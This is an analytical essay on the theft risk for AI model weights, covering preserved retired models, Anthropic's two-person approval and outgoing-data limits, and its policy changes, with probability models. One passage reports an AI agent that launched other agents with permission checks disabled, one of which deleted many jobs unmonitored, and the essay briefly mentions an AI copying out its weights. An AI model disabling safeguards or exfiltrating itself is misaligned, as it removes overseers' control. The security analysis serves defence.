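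Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, even after those models are retired. It wants to be able to make old models available again, citing the interests of users, researchers and possibly the models themselves. Claude Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026 and was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

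This archive grows with every retirement, but how much that adds to the risk of theft depends largely on how many separate places hold the models, as with replicas in data centres. If 20 retired models are kept in 20 places, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 2%. If all 20 are kept in one such place, it is 0.1%. A retired model also needs far less protection from its own users than an active one, because nobody has to run it. The archive may therefore add little to the total risk, but each model in it remains at some risk for as long as it is kept.

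Whether that matters depends on what the thief wants. A company competing for customers has little use for a model that is worse than a free download. Nevo was more worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the developer has a better one a few months later. *On model weight preservation* considers an extreme case, in which a model is so capable at, say, designing biological weapons that Anthropic has to shut it down quickly. The essay concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise, because keeping the weights could be reckless when an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out.

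Nevo is right that a dangerous ability does not expire, but the extra danger from a theft can end once an open model has the same ability, because criminals no longer need the stolen one. This is already happening with some kinds of hacking. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model that only helps with such attacks therefore stops giving criminals an advantage after about the length of the open-weight lag. The argument is weaker for biological weapons if developers of open models remove that ability before release. A stolen model could then remain uniquely dangerous for many years, and the relevant probabilities would be the 63% and 86% for losing any model, rather than the 9.5% for losing one in time for the theft to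 matter.

### Methods that outlast the model

A thief can also learn from a stolen model how to build better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, which can remain useful for several generations of models. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. One of his readers doubted this would work, but thought the format of the stolen files might help reveal the design.

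Both sides accept that stolen weights would reveal the architecture, but they disagree about how much more the thief would learn. If some lesson from the weights stays valuable for three years, a theft rate of λ = 0.2 per year gives a 45% chance that a thief holds weights taken within that time. But a rival might also learn much of that lesson from published papers or departing employees, so the theft would not account for all of the rival's gain.

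A thief can also extend the advantage by training the stolen model further, adding new abilities without paying for the original training. A rival that was a year behind could steal the newest model, improve it as fast as the developer improves its own, and stay close to the frontier long after the stolen version is out of date. Nevo thought a theft could give an attacker "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. That is plausible for an organisation with enough computing power and skill to keep improving the model, but a group that could only run the model unchanged would lose its lead as soon as open models caught up.

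### When timing matters more than the average

Measuring a model's lifetime from its release date leaves out the time before release, when it may be most valuable to a thief. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not launch Fable 5, the version for general use, until 9 June. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. If a model exists for three months before release and open models catch up six months after release, its useful life is nine months rather than six, and the chance that it is stolen in that period rises from 9.5% to 14%.

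Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be especially valuable to steal. He imagines one that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that was behind could use it to speed up its own research and overtake the leader, and the developer's next release would not undo that progress. He argues that the weights of ordinary released models are much less valuable if open models are only a couple of months behind.

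An attacker who recognises a decisive model will time the theft to capture it. If λ averages 0.2 thefts a year over five years, one theft is expected, and the chance of at least one is 63% however the risk is spread over the period. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of losing a decisive model during its six-month useful life is 9.5%. If attackers save their best methods for that model, so that half of the total risk falls in those six months, the chance is 39% (1 − e^(−0.5)).

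A developer can also concentrate its defences on a decisive model, by moving it to fewer machines and giving fewer people access to it. To do so in time, the developer has to recognise how important the model is before the attacker does. That should usually be possible, since the developer can test the model first, but an intruder who is already inside may be able to read the test results.

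## Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it required a colleague's approval before anyone could access the model's weights, and it limited outgoing data to slow any attempt to move them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these two measures among more than 100 new security controls. An attacker might start with an employee's laptop, a supplier's software, an office or a cloud service. Two-person approval makes it harder to get from there to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to take the weights out.

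An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These rules apply even to the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic does not promise to stop under its standard.

Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other controls. It also planned to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so those controls did not yet apply everywhere.

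By February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. Two-person approval now covered other sensitive resources too, and privileged cloud accounts needed a new login every hour. ai.rud.is reports that the August 2026 risk report also lists ten controls, but that caveats on six are blacked out, with no indication of which six. In February, the only redaction in the list concerned two-person approval. Outsiders can therefore read the rules but can't tell how many people or systems are exempt.

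### What a second approval does to the formula

Dean assumed that 0.5% of privileged staff were compromised, which gave a 99.3% chance of at least one spy among 1,000 people. If any one person can take the weights alone, that is also the chance that a spy is able to steal them. When taking them requires two people, the risk comes from groups that contain at least two spies.

Call the share of compromised staff s and the number of people in a group n. The chance of at least two spies in the group is whatever remains after subtracting the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

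P₂ = 1 − (1 − s)^n − n·s·(1 − s)^(n−1)

For a group of ten, the chance of no spies is 95.11% and the chance of exactly one is 4.78%. That leaves 0.11% for two or more, compared with 4.9% for at least one. Now divide the 1,000 employees into 100 such groups and let people approve requests only within their own group. The chance that at least one group contains two spies is

1 − (1 − 0.0011)^100 ≈ 10%

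Requiring a second approval reduces the total probability from 99.3% to about 10%, because both approvers must be compromised. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are compromised is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. Because s is squared, the total is sensitive both to better screening and to errors in s. Halving s to 0.25% reduces the total from 10% to under 3%, while using Dean's peak rate of 1% raises it to 35%.

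The result depends heavily on who may approve whose requests. Only the size of the groups changes in the table; the 1,000 employees and the 0.5% stay the same.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that some group contains two spies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 96% |

If any employee can approve any other employee's request, two-person approval gives almost no protection against spies who can find each other, because a company that has five spies on average will usually have at least two. Anthropic says only that a second employee must approve, and does not publish how many employees can give that approval.

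In a small group, work stops when the only person who can approve it is on holiday. An outsider can also more easily work out whom to recruit.

### When one spy is enough

The 10% figure assumes that having one spy in a group makes a second no more likely. Under that assumption, only about 2% of the groups with a spy contain another. A foreign intelligence service that knows about the rule would try to add a second spy to the same group, either by using its first recruit to identify a colleague with debts or by having someone else apply for a job on the team. If it succeeds in a fifth of the groups where it already has a spy, each group has about a 1% chance of containing a pair, and the chance of at least one pair across 100 groups rises from 10% to 63%.

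Friends and relatives brought in about a third of the recruited spies in Herbig's data, so this possibility is serious. But two spies in one group can help each other only if they know about each other, and at least three of the spies at Los Alamos did not. An intelligence service that introduces two sources risks losing both if either is caught.

Shared uncertainty about how well a service is recruiting also affects how much the two-person rule helps. With a 90% chance that 0.05% of staff are compromised and a 10% chance that 4.55% are, the chance of at least one spy among 1,000 people is 45%, and the chance that some group of ten contains two is 10%. The rule protects well if recruitment has gone poorly, but hardly at all if it has gone very well, because some group then almost certainly contains two spies. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that second case.

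A lone spy may also manage without an accomplice, by stealing a colleague's login or by giving an honest colleague a false reason that sounds convincing. If c is the chance that a lone spy gets an approval in one of these ways, and P₁ is the chance that a group contains exactly one spy, the total for G groups becomes

P = 1 − (1 − P₂ − c·P₁)^G

| Chance that a lone spy gets a colleague's approval (c) | Chance that somebody can get access to the weights |
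|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 100% | 99.3% |

Once c exceeds about 2.3%, a spy who tricks or impersonates a colleague is a bigger risk than two spies working together. The gap is wider if spies are rarer. The three known cases at AI companies suggest that about 0.01% of staff might be stealing secrets at any moment. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy among 1,000 staff is 9.5%, and the chance that two are in the same group of ten is about 1 in 22,000. But if c is 10%, the total risk is still about 1%. When spies are rare, the rule reduces the risk by a factor of roughly 1/c, however unlikely a pair of spies is.

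Several of Anthropic's other controls help keep c low. The security keys work only with the genuine website, so an employee can't give a login away to a fake page. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can connect to systems that hold weights. Those systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with a valid login, which is meant to make a stolen login useless on the thief's own computer. These measures help much less against someone who has taken control of a colleague's approved laptop while the colleague is logged in, and they don't help at all against an approver who agrees to everything.

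An attacker who controls the underlying servers might not need to make a request at all. AI agents acting for employees can cause a similar problem if they run outside the usual checks. ai.rud.is describes an episode from the August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these agents and found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The episode was not a theft, but it shows that outdated instructions can remove a safeguard without an attacker.

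### How long a theft takes

A thief who has reached the weights still has to move them, and limits on outgoing data slow this down because the file is so large. To copy a 2-terabyte model in two months, a thief has to send 16 trillion bits in about 5.2 million seconds, or roughly 3 megabits a second. An ordinary home internet connection can carry far more than that, so the rate alone would not stand out on a company's network. If the company allows only 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes six months.

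A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If monitoring has a chance m of detecting the transfer each day, independently of other days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − m)^D, where D is the number of days. The table uses an m of 1% as an illustration. It also includes a compressed copy a quarter of the size, which a thief could make by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality.

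| Limit on outgoing data | Days to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing undetected | Days to copy 500 gigabytes | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 | 98% | 0.5 | over 99% |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 | 83% | 4.6 | 95% |
| 3 megabits a second | 62 | 54% | 15 | 86% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 | 16% | 46 | 63% |

Compression undoes much of the benefit of limiting outgoing data. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, it raises the thief's chance of success from 16% to 63%. Making the model itself smaller also helps the thief, and developers have a commercial reason to do so, because smaller models cost less to run. To protect a model a quarter of the size equally well, a company has to cut its limit to a quarter.

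The limit can help even when nobody notices the theft. By Epoch's stricter test, open models caught up with the best closed ones after about six months. A thief who needs 185 days to copy a new model would therefore finish at about the time anyone could download an equally good one. A thief who took the compressed copy would still have a lead of more than four months.

The limit has to leave room for the other data the company needs to send out. If a popular service produces 100 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, its answers alone amount to 400 gigabytes a day, or 37 megabits a second. A single limit of 1 megabit a second on all traffic would shut the service down. The company can send answers to customers through a separate channel and set a much lower limit on everything else, but then it has to make sure that nobody hides pieces of the weights among the answers.

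The time a theft takes also depends on how many routes the thief can use. If each of three cloud companies has its own limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief with access to all three can take a third of the file from each and finish in 62 days instead of 185. Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

Anthropic has not published its actual limits. In May 2025 it wrote that it expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It reported that setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits would help it prepare for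 this.

### The February 2026 change of policy

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that security would have to improve as models became more capable. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote that people generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against state-backed attackers, although the policy gave few details. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years.

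Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that obligation. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against states, at about RAND's SL4, is now in the industry-wide list. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following that list on its own, because a careful developer that paused would leave AI development to less careful ones. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes a further justification: under the old rules, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

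Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the current version, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also promises "moonshot R&D for security" by the point at which AI can automate AI research, meaning ambitious projects to find ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers. By then, Anthropic would also keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Anthropic promises to do this work but does not guarantee any particular level of security. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi judged in August that the company was not close to completing the full set of measures it had planned for that point, and described its weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

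A small change in July reduced the number of people who know where the gaps are. Anthropic had previously promised to show the unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and gives the company's growth as a reason for keeping highly sensitive details within a smaller group.

### Whether partial protection is worth having

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", rules that would make developers work urgently on reducing risks. He credits the policy with focusing Anthropic's efforts on a few security measures, especially the limits on outgoing data. He still considers weight security extremely important, but says he now has a better sense of how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers,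 and that this affects what he would prioritise.

Habryka replied that he had been telling Anthropic's staff this for years. He thinks security against state hackers was never achievable without very drastic measures, because attackers have had the advantage for decades and almost no large computing project has achieved it. He had predicted that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before having to meet it. He also thinks the promise did harm. When he warned people that China would steal the weights of a powerful American model, some answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this and went on planning as if the problem had a solution.

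The February change confirms Habryka's prediction about the policy. It is weaker evidence about what is technically possible, since Anthropic gave competition as its main reason and had not tried the drastic measures he has in mind. Habryka calls his computer security background amateur, but specialists also disagree widely. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states.

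Even if Habryka is right about states, partial protection can still be valuable, because states are not the only thieves. Suppose a company faces 0.2 thefts a year, which gives a 63% chance of at least one within five years, and its controls stop every thief except states. The five-year chance falls to 22% if states account for a quarter of the original rate, but only to 53% if they account for three-quarters. The remaining thefts may also be less dangerous in one respect, because a government that steals a model capable of helping terrorists has its own reasons to keep it from them, though this is little reassurance to anyone whose main worry is a rival government.

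The controls may also lower the rate of theft by states without stopping it. An intelligence service that has to recruit two people instead of one, or keep a transfer hidden for six months, will complete fewer thefts with the same staff. But the rate is unlikely to stay low. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects attackers' motivation and skill to grow faster than its defences. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier ways of exploiting its models, such as training a copy on their answers.

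If the rate doubles every year, controls that cut it to a quarter delay the risk by two years. Starting at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2 gives a 30% chance of theft within three years, compared with 75% without the controls. Over five years, the chance is 79% even with them. The delay is very valuable if the company uses it to finish stronger defences, such as encrypting the weights while the model runs, and much less so if it treats its existing controls as sufficient.
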